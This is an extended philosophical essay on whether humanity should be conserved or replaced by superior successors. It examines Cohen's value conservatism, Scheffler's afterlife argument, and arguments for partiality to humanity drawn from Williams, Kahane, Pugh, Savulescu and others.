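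Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate personal valuing with a woman who keeps her wedding dress. A more beautiful dress would be no substitute, because she did not get married in it. To illustrate particular valuing, they imagine that Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique material and could destroy the statue to make an *Eve* that everyone agrees would be better. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should keep the *David*.

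Cohen's argument for particular valuing is based on regret. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) explains his view that if something has value in itself, we have reason to regret its destruction, and not just any fall in the total amount of value. A man who happily exchanges a fine statue for a slightly better one has no such regret. He treats the statue only as a container for beauty, like a jug he can throw away after pouring the wine into a larger one.

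Unlike the container objection, which protects only persons, Cohen's argument also covers statues and colleges, so it might cover humanity.

Nebel doubts that Cohen's argument supports a bias in favour of what exists. Someone might treasure a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, then lose it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses that is just as valuable. She may care about each dress for its own sake and still feel no great regret. Since someone can care about things rather than the value in them and still accept a replacement, Cohen needs a further reason to think that respecting a thing requires keeping it.

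### Keeping humanity with its faults

Cohen applies both ways of valuing to human beings. In passages that Pugh and colleagues quote, he asks whether he would want us to keep bad features such as envy if genetic manipulation could remove them. He would not want to remove *all* our bad features, partly because they help make us the particular valuable creatures we cherish. He adds that one reason to preserve human beings is the form of value they exhibit, and another is that "they are us".

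This gives Cohen an answer to Shiller, who thought it would be remarkable luck if humans already had just the right amount of imperfection. Cohen's argument doesn't depend on such luck, because if evolution had given us different traits, we would have had reason to keep those instead, just as the fellows of a different college would have had reason to keep theirs. Pugh and colleagues consider this a clear improvement on familiar bioconservative arguments, which often have religious roots or need an explanation of why the products of blind evolution are special.

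Cohen's argument is less helpful for deciding about a particular trait. Removing envy might leave other human traits much as they were, and Cohen gives no way to tell which faults are essential to the whole. A woman whose envy has made her miserable for years could reasonably ask why she should keep it for the sake of the whole.

Cohen's other example is a man who examines his remaining flesh, including parts of his brain, and replaces whatever is defective with perfect artificial substitutes. Much of him is already artificial. Cohen calls this "surely a ghastly scenario" and thinks our reaction shows that everybody is conservative to some degree. Pugh and colleagues are not so sure that it is ghastly. If the man were replacing organs destroyed by cancer, the case would be much less horrifying, although he would have lost just as much of his original body. This suggests that we dislike his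 attitude more than the loss of his flesh. Cohen connects the case with the idea that we should accept some things as given, which is close to Sandel's view of life as a gift and has much the same difficulties.

### Whether humanity is a thing we can keep

Pugh and colleagues raise a problem that is especially serious for *Replace*. Future humans do not exist yet, so they can hardly have the value of existing things. Unless "humanity" is itself an existing thing, in addition to the particular human beings now alive, Cohen's argument applies only to changes we make to ourselves. Everyone now alive lives out a full life in *Replace*, so there would seem to be nothing left to conserve.

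If All Souls College stopped electing new fellows, the present ones could keep their rooms and dinners for life and lose nothing, but the college would still come to an end. Anyone who regrets that thinks an institution can have value beyond its present members. Humanity could have this kind of value too, because descent, teaching and memory tie its generations together.

A successionist can use the same comparison. Oxford colleges that once elected only men are still the same colleges now that they elect women. Perhaps humanity could likewise admit artificial members and continue. This is plausible if humans and machines live together for a long time and the machines adopt human culture, but much less so if humans disappear and the machines use what is left for other purposes. So Cohen's argument supports preserving the lineage and its culture more strongly than it supports preserving *Homo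 sapiens*.

### The size of the margin

Cohen does not think we should keep every valuable thing whatever the cost. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that Otsuka edited, expresses the limit as an inequality. In simpler notation, we should replace an existing thing only if

V(new) − V(existing) > k

where V is impersonal value and k is a margin that represents the extra weight of what already exists. The figures that follow are only an illustration, and Cohen gives none.

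In *Replace*, V(new) is 150 and V(existing) is 100, so the gain is 50. Someone who cares only about total value sets k at 0 and favors replacing humanity. Replacement is also justified if k is 30. If k is 60, the gain is too small and we should keep humanity, which means giving up 50 units of value. Cohen accepts that his view requires such sacrifices and calls conservatism "an expensive taste". Even where replacement is justified, he thinks we should lament what we have lost.

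The size of k might be the same for every valuable thing, or it might rise with the thing's value. Bader points out that this choice also affects what we should save when we cannot save everything. If k rises faster than value does, we should sometimes save a few masterpieces instead of many minor works that are worth more in total. Neither a flat k of 60 nor a k of 60% of humanity's value would block *Replace* if the successors' future would be worth 1,000, and Faggella expects gains on that sort of scale. A defender of *Continue* could make k grow with the value of the replacement, but it would be strange if our reason to keep something became stronger whenever a better rival appeared.

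History is a more promising basis. Pugh and colleagues vary their example so that Michelangelo has just finished the *Eve* when he sees how to make something better from the same material. We have much less reason to save this new *Eve* than to save the *David*, which people have admired for centuries. Pugh and colleagues conclude that the reasons to conserve something are usually stronger when we share a history with it. By that standard, k should be large for humanity, because all our history is human history.

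A consequentialist, who judges acts by the value of their results, may say that history makes the old statue more valuable. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that this would explain many of Cohen's examples without any special reason to conserve. This explanation raises V(existing) in the inequality and leaves k at 0. But the totals for the three futures already include whatever impersonal value history adds, so someone who still prefers *Continue* because of its history needs a separate margin.

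Cohen declined to say how large the margin should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes an early draft in which Cohen writes that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about their proportions. He thought that deciding what to do in practice was not primarily their business. Harry replies that how much one value matters relative to another is also a philosophical question, and that people need the answer when they decide how to act. The philosopher Tom Hurka, commenting on the post, says that philosophers can make rough comparisons, but that their training may not make them better than other people at exact ones.

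Hurka's modesty is sensible about a college, where people can debate a particular proposal. But it leaves the choice between *Continue* and *Replace* unresolved, because the right answer changes when k passes 50 and Cohen's argument doesn't show whether k is above or below 50. At most, Cohen has shown that k is greater than zero, which would give us only a pro tanto reason to keep humanity.

### Before and after the replacement

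The margin also leads to conflicting judgments over time. Suppose k is 60 for humanity and would be 60 for the successors once they existed. Before the replacement, humanity counts for 160 and the successors for only 150, so we should keep humanity. If somebody replaces us anyway, the successors then exist and count for 210. An observer should then apparently be glad of a change she was right to oppose. Bader thinks this instability is a reason to doubt that extra value is the right way to express the importance of existing things. He would rather say they have a status we must respect.

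He finds a related problem when there are two possible replacements. Imagine one set of successors worth 150 and another worth 170. With k at 60, we should make the better successors, because they are worth 70 more than humanity, but not the worse ones. But if we made the worse ones by mistake, we would have to keep them, because the better ones would improve on them by only 20.

Cohen can accept some of this. A girl of fifteen may have good reason not to have a child yet, and once her son is born she may have good reason to be glad that he exists. Few people think she is inconsistent. The comparison is still uncomfortable for a defender of *Continue*, because it means that Cohen's reason supports preserving humanity only until the replacement is complete, and supports preserving the successors after that.

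Nebel uses All Souls to show the same weakness. In his example, the college admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and its fellows could reverse all this the next day. Cohen would surely want them to, but his principle gives them a reason to preserve the record label and none to restore the old college. Similarly, successors who could bring humans back would have a reason to conserve themselves but no conservative reason to restore us.

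Nebel proposes that we should preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when being preserved is good *for it*. This principle works well for people and fairly well for friendships. Whether it counts against *Replace* depends on whether humanity itself can fare well or badly. If only conscious individuals can, nobody in *Replace* suffers the kind of loss Nebel has in mind. He is inclined to think that things can also be good or bad for ecosystems and works of art, in which case they might be for humanity too, but he does not insist on this.

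### Working for people who come later

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to care whether humanity continues, based on the lives of people already alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Their own lives would be no shorter, yet most of them would be appalled. Scheffler thinks many would also lose interest in what they were doing. A scientist working on a cancer treatment that might take fifty years to develop would have little reason to continue the work, and so would someone trying to reform her country's constitution.

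In this doomsday case, the asteroid kills everyone the reader leaves behind, so the reader's horror may be mostly about them. Scheffler therefore adds an infertility case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody can have children any more but everyone now alive lives out a natural life. He expects that much of what people do would still come to seem pointless, even though the only people missing would be strangers they were never going to meet. He concludes that in some ways the existence of these strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we carry on with our work even though we know we will die.

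Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about how people would react. Harry Frankfurt, replying in the same book, thinks that music, friendship and the relief of pain would keep much of their worth, which seems right. Susan Wolf points out there that humanity will die out eventually anyway. If its end made our work pointless, perhaps the work would be pointless already. One could answer that a cancer treatment may still help millions of people before then. Scheffler's claim is strongest for projects of that kind, whose whole purpose is to help later people.

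*Replace* resembles the infertility case, except that somebody comes after us. Whether this restores the point of people's work depends on the work. A mathematician could leave her theorems to artificial successors, who might understand them better than any human reader. The successors would not need the cancer scientist's work. A novelist would need readers who cared about jealousy, ageing and death, and successors might care about these if they had grown up among humans or learned from human books. If the successors were blissful machines with no interest in the human past, the last novelists' work would have roughly as little point as in the infertility case.

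Scheffler's cases are therefore a problem for Shiller's premise that ending humanity would involve little loss. If the last generations found that most of their long-term work no longer had a point, they would lose a great deal even if nobody died early. Shiller could reply that we should design successors who would take up human projects. This would probably reduce the loss, but it would also show that the cases give us more reason to want heirs who continue our projects than to want human heirs.

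Elsewhere, Scheffler comes closer to Cohen. According to Nebel, Scheffler holds that to value something is partly to see oneself as having reason to preserve it. Valuing also involves attachment, and we can become attached only to what we are acquainted with, so nobody can value successors who do not exist yet. But nobody is acquainted with their great-great-grandchildren either. If people are attached to the human future, it must be because they are attached to something that exists now, such as a family, a religion or a science, and want it to continue.

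### Changes that conserve

Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen's view gives no sweeping objection to human enhancement, and sometimes supports it. They begin with his remark that All Souls should remain *what* it is, though not exactly *as* it is. The fellows' move from quills to typewriters to computers did not threaten the college's identity, but turning the chapel into a gym would, and so would building a glass tower in the main quad, even gradually. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects existing value and does not rupture our sense of heritage, though they admit that the notion is vague.

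Some enhancements would save existing value. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man called Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting all that he had not done. Edward takes drugs that stop him ageing and give him thirty more years. The drugs conserve his memory, hearing and strength, which are valuable and which ageing would have destroyed. In another example, Charles takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is wrecking his marriage to Charlotte. Cohen might have been sorry to see envy disappear from the species, but Charles cannot conserve both his envy and his marriage, and the marriage is clearly worth more.

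Other values can also outweigh the reason to conserve. Cohen says that justice always does, and he thinks it requires us to remove the effects of bad luck on what people have. Being born with little talent is bad luck, so Pugh and colleagues infer that he should support quite extensive genetic enhancement for people born that way. Conserving humanity would also require changing it if making people morally better through drugs were the only way to prevent a small group from destroying humanity.

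They also answer the charge that enhancement is disloyal to humanity. A man who leaves his wife for someone more charming treats her as replaceable, but a wife who helps her husband overcome his envy does not treat him that way. Loving someone is compatible with hoping they will change. This distinguishes *Transform* from *Replace*, even though their totals are equal. If people change themselves and keep hold of what they were, there may be little to regret and the margin k may be close to zero, whereas *Replace* has to overcome the full margin.

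The conservative bias can count more heavily against *Transform*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has suggested that making all future children female might count as an enhancement. Pugh and colleagues think the bias gives us a reason to reject such a radical break with human life as we know it, even if the outcome would be better. They also think it gives some reason to prefer enhancements that do not use synthetic parts. People in *Transform* lose most present human limits, which is surely closer to Sparrow's example than to buying typewriters.

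Cohen's view also seems to favour extending the lives of existing people over creating new generations, as Pugh and colleagues note. Many defenders of the human condition will dislike this consequence. Birth is as much a part of that condition as death, and a conservative who kept the present population alive indefinitely would leave little room for the newcomers whom Kass and Arendt valued.

John Danaher (2016), in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, turns Cohen's view into a general argument *for* enhancement. He assumes that we should keep the values that are part of our present way of life, even if another set might be better. He argues that automation threatens those values and that biomedical enhancement could help people keep up with machines. He concludes that we should prioritize developing it.

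Danaher's main example is a surgeon who has spent her life mastering precise movements and learning how the body works. Her hospital buys robots that are more accurate and never tire, and tells her it no longer needs her. Patients may do better, but she loses work that gave her life much of its meaning. A basic income would replace her wages but not her skill, her contribution to society or her colleagues. If the hospital had invested in drugs that steadied her hands, improved her concentration and reduced her fatigue, patients might have benefited while she kept her work. Danaher sees similar threats to existing values from automated decisions in government and from digital assistants in private life.

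The surgeon's case is convincing for modest enhancements, because a woman with steadier hands is still doing the job she loved. It is less convincing if the robots keep improving. To keep pace with them, she might have to change so much that she had little in common with the person who chose surgery. She would then have kept her profession but given up the human condition. The hospital could instead refuse to buy the robots, but then some patients would die whom the robots could have saved, and those patients are existing valuable beings too.

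### A useful bias or a principle

The philosopher Richard Chappell takes Cohen's challenge to utilitarianism seriously but rejects its central premise. We all favour the people we love, and would not exchange them for strangers with whom we could have even better relationships. Chappell thinks this preference is a distortion caused by love, though a fortunate one. Cohen turns this useful bias into a principle that applies to everyone. On Cohen's view, even someone with no attachment to a Tintoretto has reason to regret its destruction when a slightly better Picasso replaces it. Chappell sees no reason to think that the mere existence of a valuable thing calls for such regret.

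Cohen's best reply is that a collector can decide to value a painting until a better one comes along, but cannot decide to *cherish* it on those terms. If valuable things are worth cherishing, they deserve more loyalty than a maximiser gives them. Chappell can accept this point about what "cherish" means and still deny that anything deserves to be cherished before someone has grown attached to it. He compares attachment to a false belief that may be good for a person to have because it makes her happy, though that does not make it true.

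An example that settles this is hard to find, because nearly all of Cohen's involve things people are already fond of. O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), argues that our judgments about such examples do not favour Cohen's theory over more ordinary theories of value, and offers a purer test that compares two histories of the universe. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it is destroyed. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Both histories contain the same amount of value, so anyone who prefers the one without the destruction seems to share Cohen's attitude. Quigley, in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), accepts that some people will prefer it, but doubts that such an abstract preference can explain why nearly everyone is attached to what they have.

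Quigley defends the bias on more practical grounds. People grow attached to the things that make up their lives, and breaking those attachments is painful. Someone who was always ready to exchange her husband, her house and her friends for better ones would never be content with any of them. It is therefore good for people to be moderately disposed to accept what they already have. This is a persuasive answer to anyone who thinks we should train ourselves out of the bias, but Chappell could accept most of it, since he agrees that the bias is useful.

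It also gives humanity much weaker protection than Cohen hoped. If we should keep things because people are attached to them and would suffer if they lost them, the reason lasts only as long as those people do. A successionist could wait to replace humanity until everyone who minded had died, or until their grandchildren had grown fond of the machines. To rule this out, a defender of *Continue* would have to show that our attachment to humanity is a fitting response to our relation to it, and not only a habit that makes us happier. Philosophers who use partiality to repair Cohen's argument believe that it is a fitting response.

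## Partiality to humanity

Most people favour their own families without believing that their families are better than other people's. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine someone on a pier who has time to save either two strangers, who are drowning on the left, or his brother, who is drowning on the right. Ordinarily he ought to save two people rather than one, but it seems permissible for him to save his brother. He has a reason of partiality, which exists only because of his relation to the man he favours. Perhaps human beings have a reason of this kind to favour humanity:

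1. A person may favour those to whom she has the right kind of relation, even when favouring others would do more good.
2. Human beings have the right kind of relation to humanity.
3. So human beings may favour humanity, even if replacing it would do more good.

This is close to Cohen's personal valuing, but its recent defenders try to explain what the relation is and why it should count. If the argument works, a defender of *Continue* can accept that *Replace* is worth 150 and still choose *Continue*, which is worth 100, without claiming that humans are in any way better than their successors. The second premise is the difficult one. A white man on the pier who saved one white stranger instead of two black ones would also be favouring his own kind, and nobody should accept that as a justification.

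### Mattering to us

Bernard Williams defended a similar conclusion in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2002 lecture published after his death. According to a University of Oregon notice about the lecture, also titled *The Human Prejudice*, he thought that philosophers who call concern for humanity a prejudice are themselves trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

Williams begins with the old belief that humans matter in the scheme of things. Writers in the tradition of Petrarch celebrated human excellence, while Luther thought that humans were hideously fallen but that their fall was of the greatest concern to God. Few people now believe that we matter to the universe. Some conclude, as Williams thinks Bertrand Russell did, that human life has only a tiny importance. Williams thinks this repeats the old mistake of assuming that there is a cosmic measure of importance, which we could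 then fail to meet. If there is no cosmic point of view, our activities can matter only from some creature's point of view, and we have our own. So someone who puts human beings first can say that they are more important *to us* without claiming that they are more important absolutely.

Williams goes further here than a defender of *Continue* who accepts the numbers. Comparisons of impersonal value assume that one kind of creature's flourishing can be "simply better" than another's, and he doubts that we can make sense of this. He would probably not grant that *Replace* is worth 150 until somebody explained from whose point of view it has that value.

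Savulescu replies that the value of persons does not depend on any cosmic order. He argues that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whatever we want. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by appealing to his theory of reasons, which holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motivations could lead her to decide to do it. Savulescu objects that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that Williams counts loyalties and emotional dispositions as motivations and allows that imagination can change them, so an indifferent father might still have a reason to care for his son.

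That answer helps only if the father already has some motivation it can appeal to. Grau has a better answer, which does not depend on Williams's theory. If some reasons hold regardless of what anyone wants, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Savulescu would then have to show that pain gives us such a reason and that being human does not, and Grau finds no such argument in Savulescu's reply.

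Utilitarians often appeal to an Ideal Observer, an imaginary figure who knows everyone's experiences and cares about them all equally. Williams thinks that taking on all the suffering in the world as vividly as one's own would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if she could. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take on everybody's happiness as well, and would want to destroy the planet only if the suffering were greater. Grau doubts that the happiness would console anyone who felt so much pain. He compares the case to the question in *The Brothers Karamazov* of whether one would build a happy world on the torture of a single child.

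Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument here. A surgeon who felt all her patients' pain could not operate, but this is only a reason for her not to feel it, and each patient's pain still matters. Utilitarians can count everyone's experiences equally even if nobody could live with feeling them all. So Williams has not shown that an impartial comparison of *Continue* and *Replace* makes no sense. His claim that people need not make every choice by such a comparison is more plausible.

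### "It's a human being" as a reason

Williams observes that when we hear there are human beings in a burning building, we try to rescue them before we know anything else about them. "It's a human being" seems to be reason enough. He thinks racism and sexism have worked differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom said only that someone was black. They added that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and convenient for those who said it. People who give priority to humans usually offer no further reason, and Williams thinks we would struggle to find one. Humans have language and technology, but insects are amazing too, and it is hard to see what language and technology have to do with eating cows and not people.

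Another difference Williams mentions is that women and black people could speak up for themselves, whereas other animals will never argue back. A white man who thought the only question was how "we" should treat "them" was already prejudiced, but with other animals it is the only question there can be.

Singer starts from what Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, calls the equal consideration of interests. If a pig and a child are in equally bad pain, their pain deserves equal weight, though they may need different treatment. Singer thinks killing a human being is usually more serious than killing another animal, but he attributes this to self-awareness, rationality and other capacities that make someone a person. Williams asks why those capacities should matter when being human does not. If they matter because we value them, he replies, we also value being human. If they matter because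 a world with such capacities is simply better, he thinks this relies on the cosmic point of view again.

*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu, 2016) restates Savulescu's main earlier objections to Williams. The first is that a racist could also call his reason basic. Past racists did add claims about intelligence, but they could have left these out. The paper also explains why humans have rarely had to defend the priority they give themselves. As far as we know, only humans can understand the statement "she is a human being", and all humans benefit from that priority. Racism, by contrast, always had victims who could understand it and demand an explanation.

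Hopster makes the same objection to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Kagan takes seriously the idea that it matters morally whether a pain belongs to a human, though he doesn't fully endorse it. Hopster objects that a racist could just as well say that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man.

Grau thinks Savulescu has misread Williams, who was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice and admitted that the difference does not prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. That is fair to Williams, but it does not answer the objection. A racist who dropped the false claims about intelligence and said only that white people were his own kind would still be a racist. If favouring humans is any better than racism, that cannot be because the reason for it is basic.

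Savulescu's other objection uses a version of the fire case in which we learn that the human beings in the building are permanently unconscious. Few people would then send in every fire engine they had. Kahane and colleagues infer that in the original case we were moved to save those inside because we assumed they were persons. If there were time to save only one, the group would save a non-human person before a permanently unconscious human.

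This shows that being human is not enough to justify such a large rescue, but not that it counts for nothing. To find out whether it counts, we would have to vary the species while keeping personhood the same, by asking whether to save a human person or a non-human one. Kahane and colleagues ask that question later, and their answer is closer to Williams's than the unconscious case would suggest.

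### The dead, the disabled and the silicon neighbours

Grau also replies that Savulescu looks at only some of our practices. If withdrawing feeding tubes shows what we really value, other practices must count as evidence too. He borrows one from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who points out in "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978) that we do not eat our dead. A man who dies in a road accident is no longer a person, and eating him would cause him no pain, yet almost everyone who eats beef would be appalled at the idea. Grau also mentions Elizabeth Anderson's example that a child has a right to learn a language but a chimpanzee does not, even if it is clever enough to learn one.

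Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who thinks we should treat each individual according to its own characteristics, admits that it is hard to justify treating dead humans differently from dead animals. He asks whether this is a reason to doubt his theory or our practices. He could also say that we bury the dead man out of respect for the person he was, or for the sake of his family. But we also bury babies who die at birth, who were never persons on Singer's definition, and even parents with no other family would not think of doing anything else. Diamond's example is good evidence that most people's morality includes the idea of a human being as well as the idea of a person, but weaker evidence that it should.

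The strongest reason to keep both ideas may be that some humans will never be persons in Singer's sense. According to Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), Singer suggested at a conference that a rational alien attending in human disguise would have more in common with him than someone with severe cognitive disabilities would. He is right if the comparison is about the ability to follow a lecture, but many people would still deny that the alien was more one of them or that the disabled person mattered less.

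In *Humanism* (2019), Kieran Setiya defends a view that supports partiality to humanity. He thinks that some of our reasons to care about humans do not extend to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that no other animal has. His view respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, which is a considerable advantage over theories that rank individuals by mental powers. According to Grau, Savulescu favours a theory on which moral status comes in degrees, and accepts that value-based personism gives cleverer people more of a right to live. But Setiya compares humans with other animals, so agreeing with him about a disabled child and a dog does not commit anyone to a view about a disabled child and a conscious machine. *Replace* does not involve a choice between those two either.

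Savulescu thinks species membership is too arbitrary to matter, since it depends on who can breed with whom or on some genetic structure. He asks us to imagine discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We would be surprised, but we would hardly stop caring about them. Grau accepts this but concludes that the idea of a human being that matters in ethics is the everyday one, which people had long before anyone knew about genes and which would include the silicon humans. According to Grau, Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also suggests that Williams did not have a simple biological idea in mind.

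Grau's answer is convincing, but it has an implication that a defender of *Continue* may not welcome. If the neighbours count as human because they grew up, worked and married among us, an artificial child raised by human parents might come to count as human too, even though the everyday idea would still exclude a machine that had nothing to do with human life. Shiller's last humans, who have artificial children for company, might then reasonably feel that humanity had not ended.

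### From nations to the species

The racist on the pier is a problem because he and the brother appeal to reasons of the same form. Kahane and colleagues think they differ because the brother's relationship is valuable in itself, while merely sharing a skin colour is not a valuable relationship. Sharing a species does not seem to be one either, since nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of humanity. Kahane and colleagues therefore look at nations, whose members are also mostly strangers to one another.

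The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whose work on national partiality they follow, thinks partiality to a group has two grounds: the history its members share and the good they have produced together. He tests each ground by taking the other away. A former SS soldier has a long history with his old comrades, but because that history was evil, he has no good reason to favour them. An exact copy of a man's wife would have all her good qualities, but he would have no history with the copy and so no reason to favour it as he favours his wife. Fellow citizens do not usually know one another, but they may have built something like a national health service together. Hurka thinks this can justify some partiality between them, though less than if they had also been close.

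Kahane and colleagues apply both grounds to the species. Humans share the part of history in which they developed and used the capacities that make them persons. Chimpanzees share an earlier part of that history, and dogs have joined in some of the later part, but only humans took part in developing and using these capacities. Humans have also produced science, art, culture and a good deal of happiness. Kahane and colleagues grant that humans have done much evil, but think the good outweighs it.

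Not everyone agrees about the balance. Kahane and colleagues mention Schopenhauer, who called human existence a kind of mistake, and David Benatar, who argues that it would have been better if we had never existed. Someone who gave full weight to the suffering of farmed animals might reach the same conclusion without being gloomy about human life. If humanity's record is bad enough, Hurka's test counts against partiality to humanity, just as it counts against the soldier's partiality to his comrades. Unlike Williams's version, the argument therefore depends on a claim about how well humans have behaved.

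Kahane and colleagues' third consideration concerns the future. John Cottingham has argued that partiality is justified when people could hardly flourish without it. Most of what gives a person's life meaning comes from taking part in something wider that other people also keep going, such as a language, a science or a religion. So her life may go worse without other humans, including those she will never meet. Scheffler's infertility case supports this. Kahane and colleagues admit that this consideration gives a reason only to people who expect to benefit, so they also rely on the shared past.

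Like Cohen's argument, their account does not require human nature to be especially good. A person can favour humanity in this way and still share the gloomy view of many political conservatives that people are selfish and always will be, just as parents can favour a son they think will always be selfish.

### How strong the reason is

Kahane and colleagues return to the example of the fire, with one human and one benevolent extraterrestrial inside, both of them persons, and time to save only one. They think we may save the human, and that on some views we must. Partiality breaks the tie here because the two persons' claims are otherwise equal. They cite McMahan's view that partiality to one's own species could justify doing at most "marginally more" for its members, and could never lower the respect we owe to other persons.

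A tie-breaker settles only choices between futures of equal value. But Kahane and colleagues also make a stronger claim. They find it plausible that we may, "at least up to a point", save humanity rather than an advanced alien civilisation that is objectively more valuable, because a person may sometimes put her family before the greater good.

The two claims are somewhat in tension, since a reason that only breaks ties should give way when one side is more valuable. Perhaps this is because a whole civilisation includes our families and projects as well as strangers of our own species. If so, loyalty to humanity gets some of its strength from closer attachments.

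The man on the pier who saves his brother instead of two other people gives up half the lives he could have saved, while someone who chooses *Continue* gives up a third of the value she could have had. *Continue* is therefore easily permissible if we may be as partial to humanity as to a brother, but not if we may do only marginally more for humanity than for others. On Hurka's account, the permissible degree of partiality should lie somewhere in between, because we have no close ties to most humans. Neither he nor Kahane and colleagues say exactly where, which leaves the same gap as in Cohen's argument.

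Kahane and colleagues also distinguish rescuing beings from creating them, which helps the defender of *Continue* more than any of the rescue cases. In a rescue, whoever we leave behind dies, but a being we decide not to create loses nothing, because it never exists to be harmed. A weak reason of partiality may therefore be enough, since no one has a competing claim. They conclude that partiality can give us a reason not to replace humans with superior posthumans, even if the replacement would be a clear benefit from an impartial point of view.

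Shiller would reply that future humans who are never born cannot complain either. He thinks our reason to prefer a better-off population does not depend on complaints. If it did, the climate policy in the nonidentity problem would be harmless. He is right that the extra 50 still matters when nobody can complain. But partiality is usually easier to justify when nobody has a claim to what we are giving away. A couple who spend their savings on having a child, when the money might have helped a neighbour to have a happier one, have not wronged the neighbour's child, because that child does not exist.

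### Radical change and ordinary enhancement

Kahane and colleagues think partiality gives bioconservatives only some of what they want. Reasons of partiality are usually weaker than reasons that come from the value of persons, so they would be outweighed if moral enhancement were needed to prevent a catastrophe.

Like Cohen's bias, partiality can also favour enhancements that preserve something, here people's part in a shared history. Longer lives have not cut anyone off from the rest of humanity so far, and Kahane and colleagues ask why even longer ones should. Partiality is a reason against an enhancement only if the enhancement would break the history that grounds the partiality or people's connection with one another.

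Kahane and colleagues distinguish enhancements within the normal human range from those that go beyond it. A student who takes the drug modafinil may end up concentrating as well as other students already do, and she is still an ordinary participant in human life. But a sudden change that gave everyone radically different bodies or minds might leave them unable to see the human past as theirs. The argument therefore applies to some radical changes but not to ordinary enhancement.

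Even radical change may be acceptable if it is slow. Kahane and colleagues compare such change with a common account of personal identity. An old man may not remember being six, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being six, so a chain of memories connects him to the boy. A species could likewise change completely while each generation remains closely connected to the one before. On this view, partiality gives little reason to resist a gradual *Transform*, though it could count strongly against a sudden one.

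Defenders of *Continue* might answer that a chain can connect a person to someone she has no reason to care about. Davies's young couple, who slowly became cynical politicians, were connected to their later selves by such a chain. Appealing to the chain also makes it harder to allow *Transform* while ruling out *Replace*. If people gradually had more artificial children and fewer natural ones, and taught them the same songs and theorems, the cultural chain would be unbroken. Only the biological chain would end, and Kahane and colleagues deny that biology alone makes a relationship valuable.

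Williams suspected that hoping to improve humanity is close to hating it. Pugh and colleagues reply that someone can want to improve human nature without hating it as it is now. Their reply seems right about most enhancement, but less obviously right about a plan that would leave no humans.

### Aliens, hostile and kind

Disputes about loyalty to humanity often turn to science fiction, because we have never met another species that could argue with us. Williams thinks most of these stories are too easy. According to The Daily Princetonian's *finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), his lecture discussed how they typically justify the human prejudice by imagining horrific aliens who want to wipe us out. If aliens proposed to eat us because they were much cleverer, Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights instead of defending ourselves, as we would against a tiger.

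Williams therefore imagines kinder visitors. In one story, their faces seethe with what look like worms, but they are benevolent and want to live rather closely with us. In another, they are moderately good-looking and have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. Some humans collaborate and others resist, under the banner "Defend humanity". He thinks the resisters appeal to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to our species, which we rarely notice because no other creature could make the same appeal for its own species. He compares them to Basques who defend their culture against assimilation.

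In the last version, the fair-minded and far-sighted aliens conclude that our prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thinks that people who judge everything by universal principles might have to agree, since any reluctance they felt might be another prejudice. He says the only question left is then "Which side are you on?"

Singer, whom Grau quotes, answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find humanity's removal necessary to prevent much greater injustice and misery, but says that if it were necessary, we should reject the instinct to stand by our own species. Savulescu says that self-interest might make it rational to resist even if morality required us to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since the question was whether resistance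 could be *morally* justified. He finds Singer's reply more candid, though he disagrees with it.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He asks whether we should defeat them if we found a clever way to do it, and bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He says it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He bases the case for resistance on basic rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens would violate, rather than on loyalty to the species. He thinks he could accept AI successors most easily if they did not replace us by force.

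Alexander's explanation seems better than Williams's for cases where the aliens kill. Suppose instead that a human fleet sets out to kill the peaceful inhabitants of another planet. If loyalty to our species explained why we side with humans in Alexander's story, we should hope that the human fleet wins. But most people would surely hope that somebody stops it. The wrongness of killing explains both reactions, as does the victims' right to defend themselves.

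The managerial aliens kill nobody, but they alter people's minds without consent. Conscious machines could object to that as strongly as we could. So resistance to the managers need not rest on loyalty either, although Williams is right that many resisters would describe it as loyalty.

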